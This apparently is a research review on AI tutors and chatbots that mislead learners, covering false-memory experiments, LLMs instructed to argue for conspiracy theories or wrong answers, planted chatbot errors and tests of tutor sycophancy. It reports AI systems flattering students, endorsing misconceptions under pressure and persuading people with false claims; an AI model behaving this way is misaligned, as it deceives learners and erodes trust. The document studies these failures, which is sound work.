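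Chan and colleagues had instructed the LLM chatbot not only to ask questions but also to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When a witness said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the witness's attention to detail. A tutor that behaved this way would ask a misleading question, miss the error in the student's answer, and then compliment the student.

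The scripted chatbot asked the same questions but didn't confirm any answers. Its result didn't differ significantly from the online form's, so there is no good evidence here that a misleading question does more harm when it comes from a chatbot. The questions alone at least doubled the rate of false memories, and the LLM's confirmations added about ten percentage points. Within a week, the gap between the LLM group and people who had answered no misleading questions shrank from about 26 points to 16, because the latter also began to misremember the robbery.

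This result is now historical. The experiment measured how people in 2024 responded to a chatbot when researchers wrote its questions and told it to agree with users. It didn't measure how often LLMs misled people without being set up to do so, even then. People who were less familiar with chatbots were more susceptible, and there are presumably fewer of them today.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), a follow-up study, used an article instead of a video. All 180 participants read the article. Some then got no further help, while others read an honest or misleading summary of it or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This suggests that conversation itself makes false information more damaging. But the chatbot slipped misinformation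 into a discussion, so the experiment compares two ways of delivering false information and doesn't isolate the effect of questions.

Remembering an event also differs from reasoning about a problem, because a learner who is unsure about the price can redo the calculation, while a witness who is unsure about the car has only their own memory, which the question may already have changed. The witness studies are a better guide to tutoring when the learner is trying to recall something, such as a definition or what a textbook said, without looking it up.

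### When questions help

There is also evidence that questions from an AI system can improve people's reasoning. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether the logic of various statements was valid. Some got an AI system's explanation of what was wrong, some got the same kind of information as a question, and some got no feedback. The people who got questions were best at spotting flawed logic.

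This is the strongest result here for the view that questions make people think. But the AI system was always correct, so a participant who followed its questions would reach the right answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique to designers as a way to reduce overreliance (accepting an AI system's help when checking would have shown it to be wrong). Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends that designers test them with real users.

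Some of the same researchers tested a system that was often wrong, but it gave explanations instead of asking questions. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw an AI verdict and then revised their ratings. About half the verdicts were deceptive. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than false verdicts without explanations. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusions were less convincing.

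The trivia half of that experiment needs some caution because one of its printed examples is mislabeled. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation reached the correct answer. The headlines don't have this particular problem.

Together, the two experiments cover correct questions, correct explanations and false explanations. Neither has a group that got questions from a system with the wrong answer, which is the case that matters most for misleading scaffolding.

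Research on conspiracy theories is a little more relevant because it shows how questioning affects beliefs, whether or not they are true. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* studied a chatbot based on street epistemology, a style of conversation in which the questioner explores how someone came to a belief without arguing against it. The researchers recruited people who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory at 6 to 9 out of 10. Some discussed their reasons and reservations with the chatbot, while others reflected on either their reasons or their reservations without it. Another group reflected on their reservations about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

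Belief fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. So the chatbot had no clear advantage over reflecting alone, and reflection weakened ordinary beliefs roughly as much as conspiracy beliefs. Some of the drop could come from rating the same belief twice, since the researchers compared each person's later rating with their earlier one.

People can become less sure of a dubious belief without anyone arguing with them, but the same method could also weaken true beliefs, as the researchers acknowledge. If an AI tutor asks a learner to reflect on their doubts about a correct answer, the learner may well lose confidence in it. The researchers also suggest that misinformation is not a significant concern with their chatbot because it introduces no facts or statistics. This is too optimistic as a general rule about questions, since the tutor in the price dialogue offers no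 facts or statistics either and still misleads the learner.

People who said it was extremely important to them that the belief was accurate showed no significant change in any group. The researchers suspect that these people were more confident that they were right.

### Arguing people into false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found in four experiments with 3,996 Americans that LLMs can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this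 version in both directions.

Arguments against the theories had some advantage over arguments for them. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

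These safeguards would do less when a tutor's errors are unintentional. An instruction to be accurate helps when the model can identify false claims, but a tutor working from a wrong answer key can follow the instruction and still lead the learner to the wrong answer.

After hearing the case for their theory, participants in the first experiment had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. So a false belief from one conversation needn't last, though these participants received an immediate and thorough correction.

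All of this evidence is about arguments. The model made about a dozen checkable factual claims in a typical conversation, whereas a learner led by questions might get none.

### Assistants that are always wrong

The closest of these studies to tutoring is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). It used problems in physics, probability and logic, along with some factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered 30 of them alone. In the first experiment, they got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an LLM, and answered each one again. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

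The assistant built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, which had 123 students, but not in the second, which had 128. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about.

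When participants were shown the correct answers, 95% accepted the assistant's last answer if its earlier answers had all been right, and 61% did if they had all been wrong. When participants weren't shown the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. Four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to this second group because they had no reliable way to know the answers were wrong.

A third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others only saw a line stating which answer was supposedly correct. The table shows the share who gave up their right answer.

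| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line statement, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line statement, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people trusted the bad assistant more. But a bad record didn't protect them unless they saw the answers. Socratic tutoring usually resembles the condition without answers, at least until the learner gets the solution from somewhere else. A good record was also risky when the answers were revealed, because two-thirds of students whose assistant had been reliable then followed it away from an answer they had been almost certain of.

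Overall, conversations led 42% of students to give up their right answer, compared with 17% for one-line statements. This counts against the idea that a wrong answer does less harm when a learner reaches it through dialogue. But the comparison doesn't test the effect of questions, because the assistant in the conversations gave reasons and answered objections. The one-line statements offered no support, whereas a tutor that states a wrong answer would normally explain it.

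Confidence only partly protected people from being persuaded out of right answers. Jones and colleagues pooled trials from all four experiments in which the assistant's record couldn't explain the result. They estimated that an LLM would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. These rates are high, but the puzzles were chosen to be difficult and the models were told to persuade as effectively as possible, an instruction an AI tutor doesn't have.

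The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and always revealed the answers. Overall, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time, and the humans did so 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while the humans succeeded 51% and 45% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had, but nearly everyone with GPT-5 guessed it was an AI. The record may have mattered more for GPT-5 because people expect a program to be more consistent than a person, or because GPT-5 explained its correct answers better. In either case, a tutor that is usually right could be especially persuasive when it is wrong.

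Some false answers were hard for the models to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the solver has to work out when it will be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. LLMs told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations, compared with 8% for false answers in general. A tutor that only asks questions never has to state or defend such an answer.

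The main reason for caution in applying these results to misleading scaffolding is that advisors rarely misled participants without also saying something false. Jones and colleagues found only 51 cases of this in the 3,563 conversations with LLM or human advisors. When the LLMs argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations.

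## Experiments in which an AI tutor gives learners wrong help

Unlike the puzzle experiments, in which people argued with wrong assistants, some studies have given faulty help to people trying to learn a subject. Two teams presented apparently contradictory results from such studies at the same conference in July 2025. In one study, learners who encountered a chatbot's mistakes got well under half of their practice problems right, compared with well over half for learners who didn't. In the other, learners whose feedback always contained mistakes improved more than learners who got no feedback.

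In both studies, the AI tutor gave learners incorrect statements rather than questions that led them to a wrong answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about misleading scaffolding.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning introductory statistics online. The researchers built a chatbot for the course and programmed it to make particular factual errors about the topics people were studying. An error of this kind, to invent one, would be that the median is the most common value in a set of numbers. (That is the mode. The median is the middle value.)

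The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help as much as they liked. They also had an online textbook and search engines. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it. Few students doing homework have this much reason to distrust a chatbot. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

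Some people may have noticed errors without reporting them. In Li, Hsu and colleagues' *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 17 of 36 survey participants said they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. So 15% probably underestimates how often people noticed errors. But scores on the practice problems suggest that most errors still went unnoticed. Participants who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on these problems, compared with 60% to 66% for the group that encountered none.

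Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they can succeed at the subject. This may be because learners who don't know the chatbot is wrong blame themselves when they can't solve a problem.

Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, which means that chance alone didn't decide who experienced what. Random assignment should make groups alike on average, but here participants chose what to ask, which partly determined what the chatbot told them. Who notices an error can't be randomised either. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much of the difference the errors caused.

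Such an estimate depends on how well the model accounts for initial differences between people. If the people who struggled most also asked the chatbot most, they would have encountered more errors, but they would have done worse even without them. This could explain some of the gap of at least 30 percentage points, though it would take a big imbalance to explain all of it.

### Why people didn't check

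Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner who has never heard of the median knows nothing that would conflict with a false definition, and for one who already confuses the median with the mode, the chatbot's reply matches that mistake.

Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better. Li told Stevens News that chatbots can sound eloquent and confident, which makes them seem competent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. A later paper on chatbot design, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), also attributes missed errors to mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

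People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell most among women and people who knew little about statistics beforehand. Error reports therefore don't reliably show which learners are harmed most. The gap in reporting between experienced and inexperienced chatbot users may be smaller now, since many more people use chatbots.

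Li suggests introducing these chatbots only after students have learned the basics of a concept. That would help students who check replies against what they know. It wouldn't help much with a tutor that misreads a student's work, because students can't tell what the tutor has misread just from knowing statistics.

A report button also works better for statements than for questions. A learner can report "The median is the most common value" as false, but "Which value comes up most often, and what does that make the median?" contains no claim to report.

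### When a program marks answers wrongly

The earlier study by Li, Hsu and colleagues separates two of the failures described at the start, the missed error and the false alarm. It took place in late 2021 in an introductory programming course, where students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. A program much simpler than an LLM, based on words and pairs of words, marked each explanation right or wrong. It was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the course's teaching assistants.

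The researchers recruited students from the course and gave them problems like those in their homework. To produce more marking errors, they secretly arranged for two problems to be marked right and two to be marked wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students also saw model answers regardless of their marks. They then explained altered versions of the same code, with ">" in place of "<" for example, and got no feedback. Some students took part through an online survey and others in an interview. This study was also quasi-experimental, because the researchers couldn't force anyone to write a wrong answer.

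The table shows the estimated chance that a student got the altered version right, adjusted for differences between students, differences between problems, and how confident students were.

| First answer and the program's mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong answer, marked right (missed error) | 16% | 29% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67% | 67% |
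| Right answer, marked wrong (false alarm) | 36% | 62% |

Marking wrong answers as right did harm in both settings. In the survey, students who answered wrongly recognised their mistake about 75% of the time when the program marked the answer wrong, but only 20% of the time when it marked it right. The screen showed model answers in both cases, but many students skipped or skimmed them after a good mark. One said that without reading them, they would have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right." Others read them and decided that their own wrong answer meant the same thing.

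The good mark did more than make students read less. Among students who spent equally long on the feedback, those whose wrong answer had been accepted were still less likely to admit their mistake. After their errors were missed, students got the altered version wrong 91 times, and in 55 of those cases they repeated their original mistake or made more.

Stronger students were not safer from missed errors. Those who expected an A noticed them somewhat less often than their classmates did. In the survey, a missed error lowered these students' chance of a right answer later from 45% to 19%, and their classmates' chance from 24% to 11%. The researchers conclude that missed errors did slightly more harm to the stronger students, although both groups' chances fell by a little over half.

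### Giving up a right answer

The false alarms in this study, where the program marked a right answer wrong, are the closest measure of what happened to the learner in the price dialogue. In the interviews there were 37 false alarms, and students accepted the program's verdict in 8 of them. In the survey, students did not report the false verdict on 9 of 19 right answers, though some may have noticed it.

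Students mostly gave up details of wording. Across both settings, they got the altered version wrong 23 times after a false alarm, but in 22 of those cases they still understood what the code did. One interviewee read the model answers after a false alarm, decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, and later lost a mark for leaving it out because the course required that kind of detail. This is milder than coming to believe that a rise and a fall of 20% cancel out. But these students could immediately compare their answer with several good ones, which a learner with a Socratic tutor usually can't do.

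After a false alarm, survey participants had only a 36% chance of getting the altered version right, whereas interviewees did almost as well as if the program had marked them correctly. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that having to explain their thinking to the interviewer protected the interviewees. They didn't test this, and the survey figure comes from only 19 answers. If they are right, a tutor could protect learners from some of its own false alarms by asking them to explain their reasoning. But the interviewers had no wrong answer in mind and weren't trying to get students to accept the mark.

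In her dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, Li (2025) treats the marking and chatbot studies as parts of one project. The studies involved different participants and errors, but they share two researchers and a general method, so it would be good for another group to reproduce the results.

### Feedback that always contained mistakes

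The results of a randomised experiment in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict all this. The researchers divided 252 learners into four groups, which all worked on twelve mathematics problems on an online learning platform. One group got accurate feedback written by an LLM, and another got no feedback. In the other two groups, half or all of the feedback messages contained LLM errors. Learners answered the same test questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured how much their scores rose.

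Learners who got fully accurate feedback and learners whose feedback always contained errors both improved their scores significantly, and both gained significantly more than learners who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback always contained errors also spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those who got no feedback. The more errors the feedback had, the less accurate learners thought it was.

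Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, so they spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about it. This fits the group averages, but if noticing errors helped, the learners who were best at it should have gained the most. Learners who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate, yet prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much learners gained from it. This counts against the explanation, but not very strongly, because detecting such a difference usually takes a larger sample.

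The group with errors in half of its feedback had no significant gain and didn't do significantly better than the group with no feedback. Perhaps people can get used to arguing with feedback that is always wrong, but not when it is right half the time. This is a guess, and with about 60 people in a group, a real gain could easily fail to reach significance. The mixed condition is the more realistic one, since no tutor in actual use is wrong every time. A tutor that is wrong once in fifty replies differs even more from the conditions in this experiment, and its users would have far less reason to be on their guard.

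A simpler explanation is that feedback with an error can still teach the right method. Suppose a tutor explains the price problem this way: "The rise takes 100 to 120. Now take 20% of 120, which is 26, and subtract it to get 94." The answer is wrong, but a learner who follows the explanation will see that the second 20% applies to the new price, which is what the problem is meant to teach. A tutor who says "The two changes are equal, so they cancel" does much more harm, because that explanation teaches the wrong method even though it contains no arithmetic slip.

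In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues tested LLM explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned more from these than from seeing only the correct answer, but less than from correct explanations. How reassuring this is depends on how much correct explanations help. In Kumar's first experiment, correct explanations did better than answers alone. But Asher and colleagues, who tested beginners, found that explaining the correct answer did not reliably improve learning over just showing it, even though participants rated the explanations as more effective.

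Steinbach and colleagues' published summary of their experiment contradicts itself on how useful learners found feedback with errors. One sentence says that people whose feedback always contained errors found it more useful than people who saw fewer errors or none. Another says that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The second version fits better with their conclusion that researchers should measure learning and not just ask people for their impressions, so the first may be a slip. The difference matters to a student choosing a tutor, because if the first version is right, people can value faulty feedback even while they suspect it is inaccurate.

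### Mistakes that learners know about

Teachers sometimes use erroneous worked examples, which are solved problems with a deliberate mistake for students to find, explain and fix. One based on the price problem might be, "Sam says that a price of 100 goes up 20%, comes down 20% and ends at 100. Where did Sam go wrong?" It contains the same false belief as the price dialogue, but the student knows from the start that it is false.

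Worked examples that contain errors can help students learn. In 2015, McLaren, Adams and Mayer reported an experiment in which 390 middle-school students learned about decimals on a computer. Some found and fixed errors in worked examples, and others solved the same problems themselves. The software told both groups whether their work was correct. The groups did equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had fixed errors did better, although they had liked the lessons less.

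Beginners may benefit less from seeing incorrect solutions. Große and Renkl reported in 2007 that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems helped people who already knew something about probability to solve new kinds of problem, but that those who knew little did better with correct solutions alone.

This partly reconciles the two 2025 studies. The statistics learners mostly failed to report the errors and were hurt by them, whereas the mathematics learners, judging by their accuracy ratings, often suspected something was wrong. The marking study supports the same idea more directly. Students who realised that a wrongly accepted answer was wrong were more likely to get the altered version right, and they did about as well as students who had realised their mistake after a correct mark.

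Noticing the program's error seems to have undone the harm without adding any benefit. An erroneous worked example can help more because the student is looking for the mistake and finds out whether the correction is right. A learner who suspects that the tutor is wrong may have no way to confirm it. The idea also doesn't explain the mathematics experiment's mixed group, or why learners who knew more and spotted more errors gained no more from it.

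Whether wrong help misleads learners may depend on how easy the error is to notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on the wrong answers. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest that people who never see the correct answers might still notice when an advisor contradicts itself or a fact they are very sure of.

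The statistics learners may also have missed so many errors because a false definition of the median, unlike a worked solution in mathematics, doesn't have many steps that can contradict each other. Socratic tutoring probably has the same problem, because a tutor that mostly asks questions makes few statements that could conflict. The contradictions would have to come from the learner's own work, for example when the learner calculates that 20% of 120 is 24, not 20.

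### Questions compared with statements

No published experiment appears to have compared wrong guidance given as questions with the same wrong guidance given as statements. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that varied other features of wrong AI output, such as whether the program expressed uncertainty or came with explanations and sources. No study appears to have counted how often learners abandon a right answer because an AI tutor asks about it, either. The sticker experiments measured something similar, but with preschoolers and a human experimenter. The students in the marking study were responding to a verdict rather than a question.

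Asher and colleagues did compare Socratic tutoring with explanations, but with correct guidance. The adults in their experiment wrote equations for problems about fences. The Socratic group took longer but did better on later questions about the skills they had practised, and they reported more interest and less frustration. They had no advantage on questions about related skills.

In that experiment, the tutor had the correct equation and still helped participants resolve only 64% of their errors. A tutor with a wrong equation would presumably also fail to lead some learners to its answer, so its questions could do less harm than stating the answer outright. But the learners who do reach the wrong answer through questions might hold on to it more firmly, as the memory research in an earlier section suggests.

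The logic experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which an AI system's questions helped people spot flawed arguments, also used correct guidance. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who got questions wanted more information before deciding. A learner who wants more information might well check a tutor's hint.

Microsoft reproduces one of the questions from Danry's experiment, and it is quite leading. Participants had to judge the claim that no government action can bring about equality of opportunity, because a British equality bill ended in repeal. The system asked whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions must fail too. The expected answer is clearly no. It would be easy to write a question that leads the other way, such as "If even a law written to create equality ended in repeal, what does that suggest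 about government action?" The experiment doesn't show how people would have done with questions like that.

A few experiments have added questions to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) had people make decisions first with AI suggestions alone and then with an extra aid. When the aid was a set of reflective questions, people became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, though they still tended to follow some of the latter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI system's writing plans and drafts, with different prompts meant to make them think. People given "what if" prompts missed errors most often, and those given prompts about assumptions missed them least often.

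So adding questions doesn't reliably protect people, and the kind of question seems to matter. A question about assumptions directs attention to where the tutor in the price dialogue went wrong. But in both experiments, people could compare the questions with advice the AI system had already stated. Learners can't do this with a Socratic tutor, because it gives its advice through the questions themselves.

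### What a direct test would need

A direct test could build on the one outlined earlier, in which a tutor gives some learners a wrong answer and asks others only questions leading to it. The tutor would explain its answer instead of just stating it, and the researchers would record each learner's own answer and confidence before the tutor replied. Learners would be randomly assigned to these two groups or to two more whose tutor had the right answer. The wrong explanation and the misleading questions would have to contain the same mistake, so if the explanation said that the two changes are equal, the questions would have to presuppose it.

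For learners who started with the right answer, the researchers would need to report separately how many abandoned it during the conversation and how many still gave the wrong answer a week later, without the tutor. Questions might do better on the first measure and worse on the second. The groups with correct guidance are necessary because learners can go wrong after good help too. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, the most common outcome in 315 conversations was a student following correct guidance and still getting the answer wrong.

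Another group should get only neutral questions, such as "How did you get that?", after both right and wrong answers. If many learners in it gave up right answers, the questioning itself would be the problem, not the tutor's mistake. Telling half of this group that the tutor questions every answer would test whether a warning helps.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose misleading explanations made 30% of learners abandon a right answer and misleading questions made 20% do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 learners who started with the right answer in each group. If only half of learners start with the right answer, researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,200 people for these two groups alone.

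## Tests of AI tutors with scripted students

The experiment outlined above would give misleading help to nearly 1,200 people. Many researchers avoid this by writing a student's messages in advance, sending them to an AI tutor, and having people or another model judge the replies. This method is cheap and lets them show a dozen models the same student mistake. One of the tests below tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems for about $2,000.

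Tests with scripted students show which errors a tutor makes in a known situation. They can't show whether a person would have followed the tutor, because a scripted student has no beliefs. They also can't show how often tutors make errors with real learners, who write messier messages.

### Planning questions that lead out of a mistake

The debugging study by Al-Hossami and Bunescu comes closest to testing misdirected questioning. They gave models a programming problem, a student's faulty code, a test that the code fails, and a description of the misconception behind the bug. Each model had to plan a chain of reasoning that ends by contradicting the misconception, then turn each step into a question. An LLM produced most of the 227 pieces of faulty code by planting one of 40 misconceptions in a working program.

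In one of their examples, a student has to write a function that changes every "a" in a text to "x". The student uses Python's replace command and believes that it alters the original text. In fact it produces an altered copy, which the student's code never saves. Given the text "a", the function should return "x", but it returns "a". Slightly shortened, the chain goes like this:

1. The function starts with the text "a".
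2. The code's loop runs only once, and it reaches the replace command.
3. If replace works as the student believes, the text is now "x".
4. But the function returned "a".
5. The code does nothing else to the text between the replace command and the end.
6. So the text was still "a" after the replace command, which contradicts step 3.

No step in the chain may depend on a fact that the student would dispute, so the chain never includes an explanation of how `replace` works. The student has to work that out from the contradiction.

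An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted a chain only if every step was sound. It accepted 91.1% of chains from GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, the best result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.3%, while GPT-5-mini fell as low as 59.5%. GPT-5's chains averaged between five and six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of being sound, that chance would be about 98%, and a twelve-step chain would be sound only 82% of the time. So a tutor that rarely makes a bad step could still go wrong fairly often in a long sequence of questions.

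A failed chain isn't necessarily misleading, though. Al-Hossami and Bunescu checked 30 chains by hand and described the flaws they found. Some chains relied on the fact that the student didn't know. For example, one student thought Python's pop command takes the value to be deleted, when it takes a position in the list, and the chain included the correct rule only as an assertion. Other chains jumped to a conclusion. In one, the student believed Python numbers the characters in a text from 1, when it starts from 0. The reasoning was that character 1 of "I love Python" must be a space because this would explain the program's output, but other explanations weren't ruled out. Still other chains skipped a necessary step or misused a technical term.

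In every failed chain printed in the paper, the conclusion about the code is still true. A student led through one of these chains might be unconvinced, or might be told the answer instead of working it out, but wouldn't form a false belief about the code. The 9% failure rate for GPT-5 is therefore probably much higher than the rate at which its questions would have led students to a wrong conclusion.

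However, the judge may have been too lenient. Its verdicts matched a human expert's on only 77% of the 30 chains, and most of the errors described were bad chains that it accepted. It once suggested fixing the "I love Python" chain by pointing out that character 1 is visibly a space, which assumes what the student doesn't believe.

The study also reports that up to 98.7% of the finished conversations were valid, meaning that the questions followed the planned chain without giving away its conclusions. A conversation that followed a faulty chain would also count as valid.

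The main limitation is that the researchers told each model what the student's misconception was. A real tutor has to diagnose it, and the tutor in the price dialogue went wrong by finding a mistake where there was none. That couldn't happen in this test, because every scripted student was wrong and the model had been told why. All six models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones.

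### Students who want the tutor to agree

Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci, in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, present EduFrameTrap, a test in which scripted students argue back. It covers 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each dialogue, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student pushes back by citing their notes, bringing in jargon from a more advanced topic, or asking not to be told they are wrong, and sounds unsure, neutral or confident. These combinations give nine dialogues for each misconception and 3,240 in all. The main results come from 2,268 of them.

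Only the tutor's last reply counts. That reply fails if it endorses the misconception or makes the correction substantially less clear. This table shows how often the two models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed.

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-place jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| "My notes say so" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asking not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
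| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The overall rates are almost identical, but the models have different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to emotional appeals, particularly in economics (29% of the time), and Claude to jargon, particularly in chemistry (30%). How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude gave way to jargon most often when students sounded unsure (27%, compared with 12% and 14% for the others).

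These are errors the tutor missed rather than misleading questions it asked. The tutor's instruction doesn't mention Socratic teaching, and the scoring may be unfair to a Socratic tutor. If a student insisted that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out, a good tutor might ask them to try it with a price of 100. Under the test's rules, judges could call that an evasion because the tutor doesn't take a clear position.

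The same two models also judged the replies, and they disagreed about 12% of them. GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own 2,263 replies, while Claude faulted 14% of them. GPT-5.2 was also lenient with Claude's replies, faulting 5% of them while Claude faulted 14% of its own, so favouritism wasn't the only cause. Kasneci and Kasneci then reviewed all 530 disputed replies and classed 520 as failures.

They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and decided that 10 were failures. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate is about 23%, not 14%, though with so few replies it could be from about 19% to 29%. But they were arguing that the problem is serious, and independent reviewers who didn't know which model had written each reply might have been less strict.

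Kasneci and Kasneci also answer some objections. One is that softening a correction is good teaching, since blunt feedback can discourage learners and make them perform worse. Another is that a tutor should respect the conventions of the student's class, so it may be right to defer to their notes. They agree that tact, hedging and deference can be appropriate, but say a tutor fails only when it endorses or blurs a misconception it should correct, and does so because the student pressed for agreement.

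This distinction is reasonable, but the judges' disagreements show that it is hard to apply. A tutor can use nearly the same warm words to correct a student as to give in. When a student cites their notes, asking what is written in them is better than either standing firm or giving in. The student may have copied them wrongly, or the teacher may have been describing a special case.

They also respond to the objection that this is a matter of product quality, not safety, by arguing that students trust tutors and rarely check them. They haven't shown that the tutors' replies leave students with lasting misconceptions. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where they both work, describes the 14% as a warning sign to look for before a tutor is released. The figure isn't an estimate of how often tutors do this in normal use.

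Tutors can also accept students' errors without any pressure to do so. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) calls these responses "Agreeable Inaccuracies" and gives the example of a tutor that praises a student for saying that ice freezes at 32°C. An LLM judge found 83 such responses in conversations with SocraticLM, a model trained on Socratic dialogues, and 40 in conversations with the researchers' own Socratic tutor. The totals aren't directly comparable, because some tutors produced far more text than others.

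### What the SafeTutors figures count

The best-known result from SafeTutors, a test by Hazra and colleagues, is that "pedagogical failures" rise from 17.7% with a single student message to 77.8% in a longer conversation, according to the abstract. These figures are easy to misread because they cover only one of the test's 11 kinds of harm, pedagogical relationship risk, which consists of encouraging a student to trust the AI too much, depend on it or become emotionally attached to it. A tutor can do all of these without saying anything false, so the figures don't measure how often tutors teach something wrong.

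False content is a separate category, and it went the other way.

| Harm rate | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship harm, average across models | 17.7% | 77.8% |
| Relationship harm, GPT-5-mini (range across subjects) | 9–22% | 88–93% |
| False or misleading content, average across models | 60.5% | 11.9% |
| False or misleading content, GPT-5-mini (range across subjects) | 4–12% | 0–6% |

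In the longer conversations, which last five to eight turns, the scripted student pushes the tutor toward a particular failure. The 77.8% therefore reflects how badly tutors cope with that pressure, and doesn't show that ordinary tutoring gets worse as it goes on. Hazra and colleagues suggest that false content fell because the extra context helped the models stay accurate. That may be right, but the short and long tests also used different student messages, which could explain the drop.

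The researchers also measured separately how often the models gave answers away, whether or not those answers were right. With single messages, Qwen2.5-72B did so in 38% of its chemistry replies, while the lowest rates among the models were about 15%.

Ten of the 11 models were open-weight (anyone can download them). These ten were already old when the test came out in 2026, and some dated from the GPT-4 era. GPT-5-mini, the only proprietary model, produced much less false content than the others. The 60.5% average is therefore a poor guide to current tutors.

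### Correct solutions that look unusual

None of the tests so far measures how often a tutor treats correct work as wrong, because the scripted student is always wrong or pushing for something harmful. Measuring this would require scripts in which the student's work is correct.

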